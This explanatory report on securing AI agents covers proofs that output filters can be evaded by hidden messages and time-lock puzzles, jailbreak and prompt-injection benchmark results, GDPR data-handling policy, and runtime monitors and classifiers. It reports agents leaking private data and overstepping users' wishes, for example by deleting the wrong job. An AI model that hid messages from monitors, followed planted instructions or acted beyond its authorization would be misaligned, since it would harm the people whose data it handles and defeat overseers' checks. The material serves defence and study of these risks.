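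This proves that an output filter can't guarantee a correct decision, but it doesn't show how often the filter would be wrong. Nearly every message thanking a supplier for an invoice has no hidden meaning. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the models of 2023 made mistakes when transforming text, though tools that run code could help. The strict result doesn't apply to a filter that also sees the model's input, such as an exchange classifier, because the input may contain the instructions for the disguise.

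#### Harmless parts

Access to the input helps a filter less when an attacker collects the parts of something forbidden in separate conversations. Each answer is harmless on its own, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time never checks them together. For example, the accounts assistant might tell a caller a supplier's customer number in one conversation, the date of its last payment in another, and the amount in a third. Together, these details could be enough to impersonate the supplier on the phone. Glukhov and colleagues add that a tool such as an email program could also combine permitted outputs into something harmful.

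Even a filter that allows only two different outputs lets an attacker extract a secret one bit at a time. The ChatGPT leak relied on the same principle. But the attack requires repeated access and a model that reliably follows the instructions, and combining parts works only if the attacker knows which parts to request and how they fit together.

A company can still restrict the agent to pre-approved outputs. The accounts assistant might send suppliers only standard letters, but then it couldn't handle unusual queries. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

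### A cryptographic limit

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for any language model M, there can be a second model M′ whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the outputs of M. This holds even when the filter sees both the prompt and the answer, and even when it runs for longer than the model, as long as its running time doesn't grow exponentially.

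The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, chooses a number r, and computes

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Without p and q, the best known method is to square r again and again, t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Someone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

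For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then n = 33, and an outsider needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and an enormous t, the outsider can't finish, while the creator still has little to do.

A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. M′ replaces some of that randomness with a puzzle that hides a harmful message. The puzzle looks random to anyone who can't solve it, so the text reads like ordinary output from M. Ball and colleagues define harm by the hidden message, using an imaginary judge that represents real-world consequences and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Their other main result is a similar limit on prompt filters (which would include sanitizers) that run much faster than the model.

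These results assume that time-lock puzzles are secure, as cryptographers widely believe, and that the model was built to deceive the filter. Ball and colleagues admit that their models are contrived but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model behaves this way.

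The theorem also does not rule out useful filters. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is easy to build when harmful output is easy to recognize, such as an account number in its usual form. Their conclusion applies to filters that sit outside the model and have no access to its internal computation.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The theoretical limits matter most when someone is trying to disguise data in the output. When the accounts assistant attaches the wrong statement by accident, the account number is not disguised, so a simple comparison can catch it. A careless attacker may not disguise it either. A simple filter can therefore prevent many leaks, even though a determined attacker could get past it.

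Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its constitutional classifiers, filters that guard against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers learn from examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it also added 23.7% to computing costs, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals across 5,000 ordinary conversations.

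The newer version from Cunningham and colleagues costs much less because it begins with a linear probe. As the model writes, it computes long lists of numbers for each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score, with almost no extra computation. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't block a whole answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier examines the conversation, and the final score is

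z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The probe reads the model's internal computation, so it isn't the kind of external filter that Ball and colleagues ruled out. A company that rents its model usually can't build such a probe, because it can't access that computation.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

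| Design | Added computing cost, relative to the first design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

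Anthropic estimates that the final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, because the probe passes just 5.5% or so of traffic to the classifier.

The evidence for greater security is weaker because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Expert attackers outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks (ones that work across most questions in a subject) against the third design, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one against the final design when Anthropic published the results in January 2026.

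How much refusals fell also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and compared with that, the drop is about a third.

The tests covered questions about weapons, not leaked bank details or tool calls, and the difference could matter because disguising an answer can make it worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks that used disguised text to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Even an imperfect filter therefore hinders someone seeking weapons advice, who needs the model to reason well while disguising its answer. A thief who wants an account number only needs the accounts assistant to copy ten digits and disguise them, which takes far less skill.

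## What must a data-handling policy cover, and how is it enforced?

A data-handling policy sets out which data an agent may read, send and store, and how long it may store it. Output filters depend on these rules. For example, a filter can stop a letter containing the wrong account number only if someone has decided who may receive which numbers. The policy must also cover places that an output filter doesn't reach, such as the model provider's servers and the agent's own logs.

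Suppose a private customer has paid the company twice, and a clerk asks the accounts assistant to refund her. Her record contains her name, address, bank account number, payment history and a note that she once paid late because of an operation. All of this is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The note is also health data, one of the "special categories" that get extra protection under the GDPR.

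### The path of a customer record

The company first has to decide which parts of the record in the customer database the assistant needs. A refund requires the name, the account number and the two payments, so the database tool should return those fields and leave out the health note. The Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD) gives a similar example in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). To find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an agent could ask the organizer about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. AEPD applies the same test to each step of a task. For instance, an agent needs the recipient's name to send an email, but not to check the email's grammar.

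The harness adds the tool result to the prompt, and the company has to decide what else that prompt may contain. If the assistant prepares ten refunds in one run, the prompt contains all ten customers' details while it writes to each customer, and it could mix them up. Using a fresh prompt for each customer would prevent this but would be slower.

Unless the company runs the model on its own computers, every prompt goes to a model provider. Each new prompt repeats the earlier ones, so the provider receives the record again at every step. The company must decide which providers may receive it and in which countries, how long they may keep it, and whether they may use it to train models.

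The assistant then calls a payment tool and an email tool, each of which is another recipient. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) describes a failure in which private data that one step needs also goes to tools, or into free-text fields, that don't need it. If the assistant mentioned the customer's operation in the payment reference, which is a free-text field, the remark would appear on her bank statement.

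After the refund, the agent may add to its long-term memory, which can include facts about a person, past cases that serve as examples, and rules for doing a task. An example of how to handle a double payment could help next time, but it would work just as well without the customer's name. AEPD asks companies to consider whether an agent needs past customers' data in its memory when it helps later customers. It also suggests dividing memory by purpose, case and user, so that a password a user supplied for one purpose isn't available for another.

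The log holds the prompts, tool calls and results, so it may contain another copy of the record. The company has to decide who can read it, because developers without access to the customer database may open the log every day to look for bugs.

Finally, the company has to delete the data when it is no longer needed or when the customer makes a valid erasure request. Deleting the database entry leaves the copies in the agent's memory, the log, the email system and possibly the provider's servers. A usable policy lists these copies and makes someone responsible for deleting each one.

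### Contextual integrity

Whether data may properly be shared depends on the setting, so a list of sensitive data can't settle who may receive a record. In 2004, Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a view of privacy in which a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the condition on which the information is passed, such as confidentiality. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

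The customer had good reason to send the note about her operation to the clerk who handles late payments, but including it in a report to the sales team would be improper, even though the clerk and the sales team work for the same company.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 936 office tasks built around this idea. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the files the agent reads include a background check. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put the background check in the update.

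For each task, a language model proposed items that the agent should protect, drawn from a fixed list of 39 types, and named the people who shouldn't receive them. The researchers then had a model judge each item from three points of view, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one relaxed. They kept the item only if all three agreed that sharing it would be wrong. A further check compared the forbidden flow with the text of a privacy law, and another confirmed that the agent could finish the task without the protected items. After each run, a model looked for protected items that had reached a forbidden recipient. These are some of the results:

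| Model | Harness | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
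| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than a company should expect in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. They also worded the requests to encourage oversharing without asking for it, for example by requesting a briefing that a reader could understand on its own. The agents never saw the privacy rules, so the test measured how they behave by default rather than how well they follow a policy.

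Claude Opus 5 leaked data in 32.5% of tasks in one harness and 43.6% in another, so a company can't judge the risk from the model alone. The agents tested also completed nearly all the tasks, so a high completion rate doesn't show that an agent handles data properly.

Repeated runs exposed more leaks, but mostly in the same tasks. When Opus 5 in Claude Code ran each task five times, 46.0% of tasks leaked at least once. If each run had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, the figure would have been 86% (1 − 0.675⁵). A company could therefore find many of its own risky tasks by running each routine task several times with invented data.

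On average, agents leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time, US social security numbers 29.4%, booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. A simple output filter also works best on fixed formats such as card numbers, so it would help least with the data that agents leak most often.

### Access rights taken from the user

The simplest way to enforce a policy is to give the agent the same access as the person using it. An agent working for a clerk who can't open the payroll files can't open them either. Companies already maintain access rights for their staff, and ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model writes.

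A user's access rights are usually much broader than one task requires. A clerk with access to 50,000 customer records may open only one to make a refund, but an agent with the same access could search all of them in a single run. An attacker who hijacks the agent could do the same. The problem is worse for agents that operate the user's screen and cursor, since they can see and do whatever the user can. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, gives an example of poor design in which agents are connected to databases they don't need for their tasks.

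Access rights also control only who can read the data where it is stored. Once the assistant has read the customer's record, the clerk's permissions don't stop it from emailing the record to a colleague who has no access to the database.

Permissions can also outlast the task a user granted them for. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AEPD urged people not to give agents permanent authorizations. If the assistant's access to customer records expired after each batch of refunds, an attacker who hijacked it by email the next day could reach less data.

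### Sensitivity labels and loss-prevention rules

A sensitivity label is a tag on a document or email, such as "confidential". Data-loss-prevention (DLP) rules determine what software does with labelled or recognizably sensitive content. One rule might stop confidential files from leaving the company, and another might stop an AI assistant from processing them.

A rule that relies on labels works only if the documents have already been labelled. AEPD notes that emails, minutes, reports and other unstructured material make up a large share of an organization's data and are hard to catalogue. It suggests automatic labelling, but the software can miss some documents, which the rule then lets through.

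Labels can also get lost as the agent works. If the assistant summarizes a confidential email, the summary has no label unless the harness adds one. Information-flow control, a form of containment discussed in a later section, addresses this by carrying labels with the data.

#### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A correct label and a suitable rule don't protect data if the software fails to apply the rule. This happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their work emails and files. Customers had labelled emails confidential and set DLP rules to keep them from Copilot, but it summarized some anyway.

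*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* quotes a Microsoft advisory of 3 February 2026 that attributes the fault to a "code issue". The error let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the inbox was unaffected. But sent replies often quote the messages they answer, so some received text may also have been exposed.

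Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) also gives this as the date it was first identified, while the US broadcaster WFMD treats it as the date the fault began. Copilot could have been summarizing such emails for some time before anyone noticed. The fix followed in February. TechRadar described it as still rolling out, while *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026), a less established source, reported that Microsoft had deployed it worldwide.

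A Microsoft spokesperson told the technology outlet CyberGuy, in a statement that WFMD published, that users had written the affected emails themselves and that the emails were stored in their own folders in the desktop version of Outlook. Microsoft also said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish.

If that is right, the fault itself showed no one an email they weren't allowed to read. The DLP rule still failed, and companies have good reason to want such a rule even for text the user is allowed to read. A clerk might ask Copilot for a summary of the week's refunds and forward it without noticing that one line came from a confidential draft about a customer's health.

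Some companies may also have expected too much from the labels alone. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, content that a label excluded from Copilot in certain Office programs remained available to Copilot in Teams and in Copilot Chat.

A company can test for both problems without access to Microsoft's code. It could add a labelled email containing an invented phrase to every folder, then ask about the phrase in each program where staff use the assistant. It would have to repeat the test after updates, which can break a rule that used to work.

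### Redaction and reversible placeholders

Redaction removes personal data from text before the harness sends it to the model. Pattern matching finds account numbers and email addresses, and a trained model looks for names and other details without a fixed format. But the accounts assistant has to write to the customer and pay her, so deleting her name and account number altogether would make the task impossible. Reversible placeholders solve this:

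1. The harness replaces the customer's name with a code such as CUSTOMER_1 and her account number with ACCOUNT_1.
2. It stores a table of codes and real values on the company's own computers.
3. The model provider receives only the codes, and the model uses them in its replies and tool calls.
4. The harness puts the real values back just before it runs the payment or email tool.

Redaction software can miss identifiers, and the more identifiers a text contains, the more likely it is that at least one remains. If the software finds 98% of identifiers and its errors are independent, the chance of removing all 20 from a customer's correspondence is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. About one such correspondence in three would still contain at least one identifier. The success rate per document matters more to the customer than the rate per identifier, and it is much lower.

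Some text identifies a person without containing a name or number. Anyone who knows the customer might recognize her from her village, her trade and the month of her operation. Removing every such detail could also remove information the agent needs. The Minimizer, the filter on tool calls, lowered an agent's utility in this way.

Placeholders can cause mistakes. If the customer's name is spelled two ways in the correspondence, the harness may give her two codes, and the assistant may treat her as two people. Placeholders work well for account numbers because the model rarely needs to read them and can't miscopy digits it never receives.

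Placeholders offer less protection against hijacking. A planted instruction could make the assistant email ACCOUNT_1 to an attacker, and the harness would replace the placeholder with the real account number. To prevent this, the harness has to check whether the recipient is allowed to have the value before restoring it.

Placeholders also don't take the data outside the GDPR. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymization. As Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains, the same data can be personal for a company that can identify people and anonymous for an independent recipient that can't. But if the company can re-identify the customer, the data also remains personal for its processors, the firms that handle data on its instructions.

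A model provider acting as a processor would therefore be handling personal data even if it saw only codes. The commentary describes the Board's reasoning as hard to follow, and the final guidelines may differ. Placeholders would still reduce the harm from a breach at the provider.

### Provider contracts

Once a prompt leaves the company, what happens to it depends mostly on contracts. In 2023, soon after Samsung let semiconductor staff use ChatGPT, employees pasted confidential source code and material from a meeting into it. No attacker was involved, and the employees were only trying to get their work done. Bloomberg reported that May that Samsung had banned such tools on company devices, partly because it feared that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve and delete.

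An agent sends data to the model provider at every step, so the company needs a contract with the provider that covers storage, training, deletion, the countries involved, and any other firms the provider uses. A ban on pasting isn't enough, because it depends on employees obeying it and doesn't cover what the agent sends. For a model that serves several purposes, AEPD recommends a "no log" policy, under which the model service records each request's origin and type but not its content. The company can keep the content in its own logs, with a separate log for each purpose.

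The company usually can't inspect the provider's servers to confirm that data has been deleted. AEPD also warns that providers of online services often change their terms, and sometimes the service itself, unilaterally and without notice. It advises companies to keep reviewing the terms after choosing a provider, and suggests that an agent could help. A contract for the company's account also doesn't cover employees' use of personal accounts.

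Training is the most contentious of these terms. Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 2026) that several technology companies had planned to train models on data taken from private messages through agents. After the Commission intervened, the companies committed not to do so. The Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU, considers such training a breach of the GDPR.

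The authority was concerned about people who write to someone with an agent, since they probably don't know that the agent exists or may process their messages. The customer who emailed the company about her operation is in a similar position, although the statement concerns private communication services and doesn't settle how the rule applies to a company's mailbox. The authority also told the companies not to train on special-category data, such as information about her health, unless they fully comply with the GDPR.

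### Retention limits and the need for logs

A retention limit sets a date for deleting each kind of data. Ordinary software can enforce the limit in a database, but the deletion must reach every copy. A summary in the agent's memory may outlast the email it was based on, and a backup may outlast both. AEPD points out that switching off memory storage is different from telling the model in a prompt to disregard what it has stored, because the instruction leaves the data in place.

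Logs make retention harder because investigators need data that the company is supposed to delete. If the assistant sends a refund to the wrong account, they must find out what it read before it acted. Planted text can stay in an agent's memory for weeks, so a log that the company clears every few days might no longer show where the text came from. AEPD recommends recording a decision's inputs, intermediate data and random settings so that staff can reproduce the decision. It adds that logs help a company show which data it has used and answer people's requests about their own data.

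The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The AEPD warns that detailed logs can turn into surveillance of the staff who use an agent, and that someone might steal the logs or reuse them to train a model. When one model serves several purposes, its log can combine data about one person that the company had kept separate.

AEPD recommends recording only what traceability and security require, replacing names in the logs with codes, and setting expiry dates. One way to do this is to keep two logs. The first would keep the full text of every prompt and tool result for perhaps 30 days. The second would last a year and contain only the time, the tool, an internal record number and the outcome of each check. If a monitor raised an alarm, staff could preserve the relevant part of the full log for the investigation.

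The drawback is that if someone discovers an attack on day 31, the second log will show that the assistant changed an account, but not the sentence that made it do so. If that log also contained a cryptographic hash of each email, a short fingerprint computed from its text, investigators could confirm that a suspicious email still in the mailbox was the one the assistant had read. They couldn't recover a deleted email from its hash. But a plain hash of an account number alone protects it poorly, because a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and find the match.

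An erasure request doesn't always require the company to delete everything. The GDPR has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so the record of the refund may have to stay in the accounts. Keeping the health note would be much harder to justify. The company therefore needs to be able to find and delete individual parts of the log. The EU's AI Act adds logging duties for some systems, which a later section covers.

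### How data-protection authorities apply the GDPR to agents

The authorities treat an agent as a tool of the organization that uses it. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, so the accounts company remains the controller when the assistant does the work. The AEPD stresses that using an agent is a means, never a purpose in itself.

Other firms' roles under data-protection law depend on what the agent sends them and why. A website that supplies a bank's opening hours without being able to identify the user has no role. A model provider that receives the customer's record to help with the refund is normally a processor. If the provider also trains a model on the record for its own benefit, that separate use needs its own legal justification. AEPD expects the controller to document every data flow and each recipient's role, which is difficult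 if the agent can choose new services as it works. A fixed list of permitted services makes the documentation manageable.

The GDPR also requires a specific purpose, and the ICO warns that organizations may define purposes too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks. The accounts company might write "prepare supplier payments and customer refunds" and use that to decide what data the assistant needs, whereas "help staff with their work" would justify access to nearly everything.

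People have a right to know who receives their data and how long it will be kept, and agents can change both. ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* describes the Irish data protection authority's review of work on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The authority was also dealing with five companies over the launch of agents, and the only common problem it had identified so far was a lack of clarity about how the agents worked and used personal data.

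The customer can also ask for a copy of her data or have it corrected. AEPD expects companies to design an agent's memory and logs so that they can meet such requests. In practice, companies need to be able to search both by person. Staff have rights too, so a clerk could ask for the prompts he or she has typed.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Much of an agent's work falls outside the article, probably including returning a duplicate payment, but refusing a customer credit because of her payment history could fall within it. The company would then have to meet one of the article's conditions, such as explicit consent, and let her ask for a person to review the decision.

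Much of this is still general advice. AEPD calls its document an introduction, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO's January 2026 report is explicitly not guidance. ICO executive director William Malcolm announced in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. He warned that it would act before then against organizations that rush consumer agents to market without considering privacy or giving users meaningful control.

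## What can runtime monitoring see, and can it act in time?

A runtime monitor is a rule, a model or a person that watches an agent's steps as the agent works and can raise an alarm or stop it. The monitor reads many of the records that a data-handling policy governs. An output filter usually judges one piece of text, whereas a monitor can also compare steps. Suppose the company lets the accounts assistant edit supplier records, and the assistant changes a supplier's bank account two minutes before drafting a large payment to that supplier. Either step could be routine, but together they look like fraud.

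### What a monitor can read

The harness builds every prompt and runs every tool call, so it can record both, along with the results and any reasoning the model writes before acting. The operating system can log which files and programs the agent used, and the network can log which addresses it contacted. The systems the agent acts on, such as a bank or an email service, usually keep their own logs.

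| Record | What it could show about the accounts assistant | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool results | The supplier's email, including the planted sentence | Whether the sentence influenced the model |
| Tool calls | A request to change the supplier's account number | What the other system then did |
| Stated reasoning | A remark that the email asked for the change | Influences that the model didn't write down |
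| Operating-system and network logs | A connection to an unfamiliar address | What the connection was for |
| Logs of the receiving system | The new account number and the login that saved it | Why the assistant made the change |

An agent's stated reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. But this reasoning doesn't include everything that influences the model's behavior, and newer models tend to show less of their reasoning.

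One advantage of the receiving system's log is that the agent doesn't write it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises companies to keep records out of the agent's reach and to treat the agent's own account as a claim rather than evidence. It also criticizes recent US guidance on AI incidents for leaving identity records, such as access tokens, off its list of things to monitor.

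### Recording an action or stopping it

Logging a bad payment helps investigators but doesn't stop the payment. To stop it, the harness has to hold the tool call until a check finishes. This delays the agent, and the check can use only what has happened so far.

A monitor that runs alongside the session doesn't delay each step and can respond to a suspicious sequence, but it can stop only the steps that remain. A review after the session has more time and can compare hundreds of sessions, but it can only find harm and help people repair it.

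When a monitor needs to check an action depends on whether someone can undo it. If the assistant drafts a wrong payment, staff can still delete the draft if the alarm comes an hour later. An email containing another supplier's bank details cannot be recalled after a few seconds, so the monitor has to check it before it is sent.

### Fixed rules: the LivePI defence

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested prompt injection on a real installation of OpenClaw, an agent that works with its user's email, files and messaging apps. The agent used live test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, whereas AgentDojo simulates email, file and messaging services.

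The benchmark has 169 attacks, which combine seven channels, 12 techniques and five goals. The goals include forwarding a summary of private emails, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. An attack counted as successful only if the planted content affected the agent and the attack achieved its goal. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

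Without the defence, attacks succeeded between 10.7% of the time (on Claude Opus 4.6) and 29.6% of the time (on Gemini 3.1 Pro). Attacks by email, the channel closest to the accounts example, succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded on all five models. The harness had passed messages from any group member to the model as if the user had written them, so a stranger's request had the user's authority.

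The defence has two layers, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does:

1. Before the model reads a prompt, a pattern matcher looks for suspicious instructions, such as requests to ignore earlier ones or reveal secrets. It passes on its findings but doesn't decide which tools may run.
2. When the model requests a tool call, software describes the call in a standard form. The description covers the tool, its arguments, the likely effect and cost, and the pattern matcher's findings. It also records whether the session has "taint", a mark that untrusted content has entered it.
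3. Fixed rules turn that description into one of three decisions. The harness runs the call, blocks it, or pauses until a person has reviewed it.

The rules can allow a command that inspects local files and stop one that reads passwords or sends data elsewhere, even though the agent runs both with the same tool. For the accounts assistant, the company might allow drafts to known suppliers, require review for a change of bank details, and block any email with a payroll file attached.

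Zhao and colleagues used general rules against common dangers and added seven for the test environment, such as one protecting the wallet's credentials. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% (46 of 169 cases) to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The rules sent eight calls to review and blocked one.

One interruption per 14 tasks or so is a low rate. But Zhao and colleagues note that their extra rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks, so a company with more sensitive tools could expect more interruptions. They also measured the share of calls held up, not how many tasks the agent completed.

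The figure of zero also counts calls sent to review as intercepted, which assumes that the reviewer would refuse them. The researchers wrote the rules with LivePI's attacks in mind, tested the defence on one model, and make no claim of general protection. The result is good evidence that simple rules can block dangers a company has already listed.

Some rules that work for a general assistant would work badly for the accounts assistant. It reads outsiders' emails in almost every session, so nearly all its sessions would be tainted. A rule that sent every later email or payment draft for review would hand most of the work back to staff.

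Fixed rules give the same result every time, and no wording in an email can create an exception. But they can't establish whether the user wanted a particular action. The tool call to delete a supplier record would be the same whether the user asked for the deletion or the assistant guessed that the record was a duplicate.

### A second model that judges the action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model, a classifier, makes most of these decisions instead. Actions that only read or search run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them later. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

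The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates it again, reasoning at length before deciding. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower stage rarely runs.

The classifier's instructions include more than 20 rules against actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs or sending internal data to an outside service. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block that deletion because the job could have belonged to someone else.

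The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier, and tool results because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

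Anthropic measured the errors of each stage on three sets of actions:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Among 10,000 harmless actions, the fast filter would stop 850, and the second stage would release all but 40 of them. But with the second stage, the classifier misses well over twice as many dangerous actions as the fast filter alone. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

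In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. It could similarly treat a request to "sort out the supplier list" as permission to delete records.

Even at a 0.4% false positive rate, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. A block therefore doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Letting the agent continue also gives a misled agent more chances to leak data. At the 5.7% miss rate for leaks, at least one of three independent attempts would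 get through 16% of the time.

An outside test had much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 81% of risky actions in 128 scenarios. The figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and the article is a second-hand summary. But many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier, which is a weakness in the design.

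Anthropic has since strengthened the system, following tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company gave the classifier more context, such as whether the agent was about to send code to a public or a private location. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% in tests that included attacks Anthropic had never seen.

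Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested indirect prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that checking actions helps. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. The attackers had optimized their text against an older Anthropic model, so these figures don't measure how often an attacker who adapts to the reviewer would succeed.

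### Human approval

Australia's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions. A person has knowledge that rules and classifiers lack, such as that a supplier closed last month, but their approval is only useful if they read the request.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to the later one. Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

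They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to work out the other combinations:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

People who approve requests at this rate would add little as a second check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

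Anthropic sells the product that did better in this study. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so accounts staff handling their own company's money might be more careful. Still, the decline within sessions suggests a risk for any company that plans to have someone approve hundreds of payments in an afternoon.

Data from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

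Many users also avoid some or all of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

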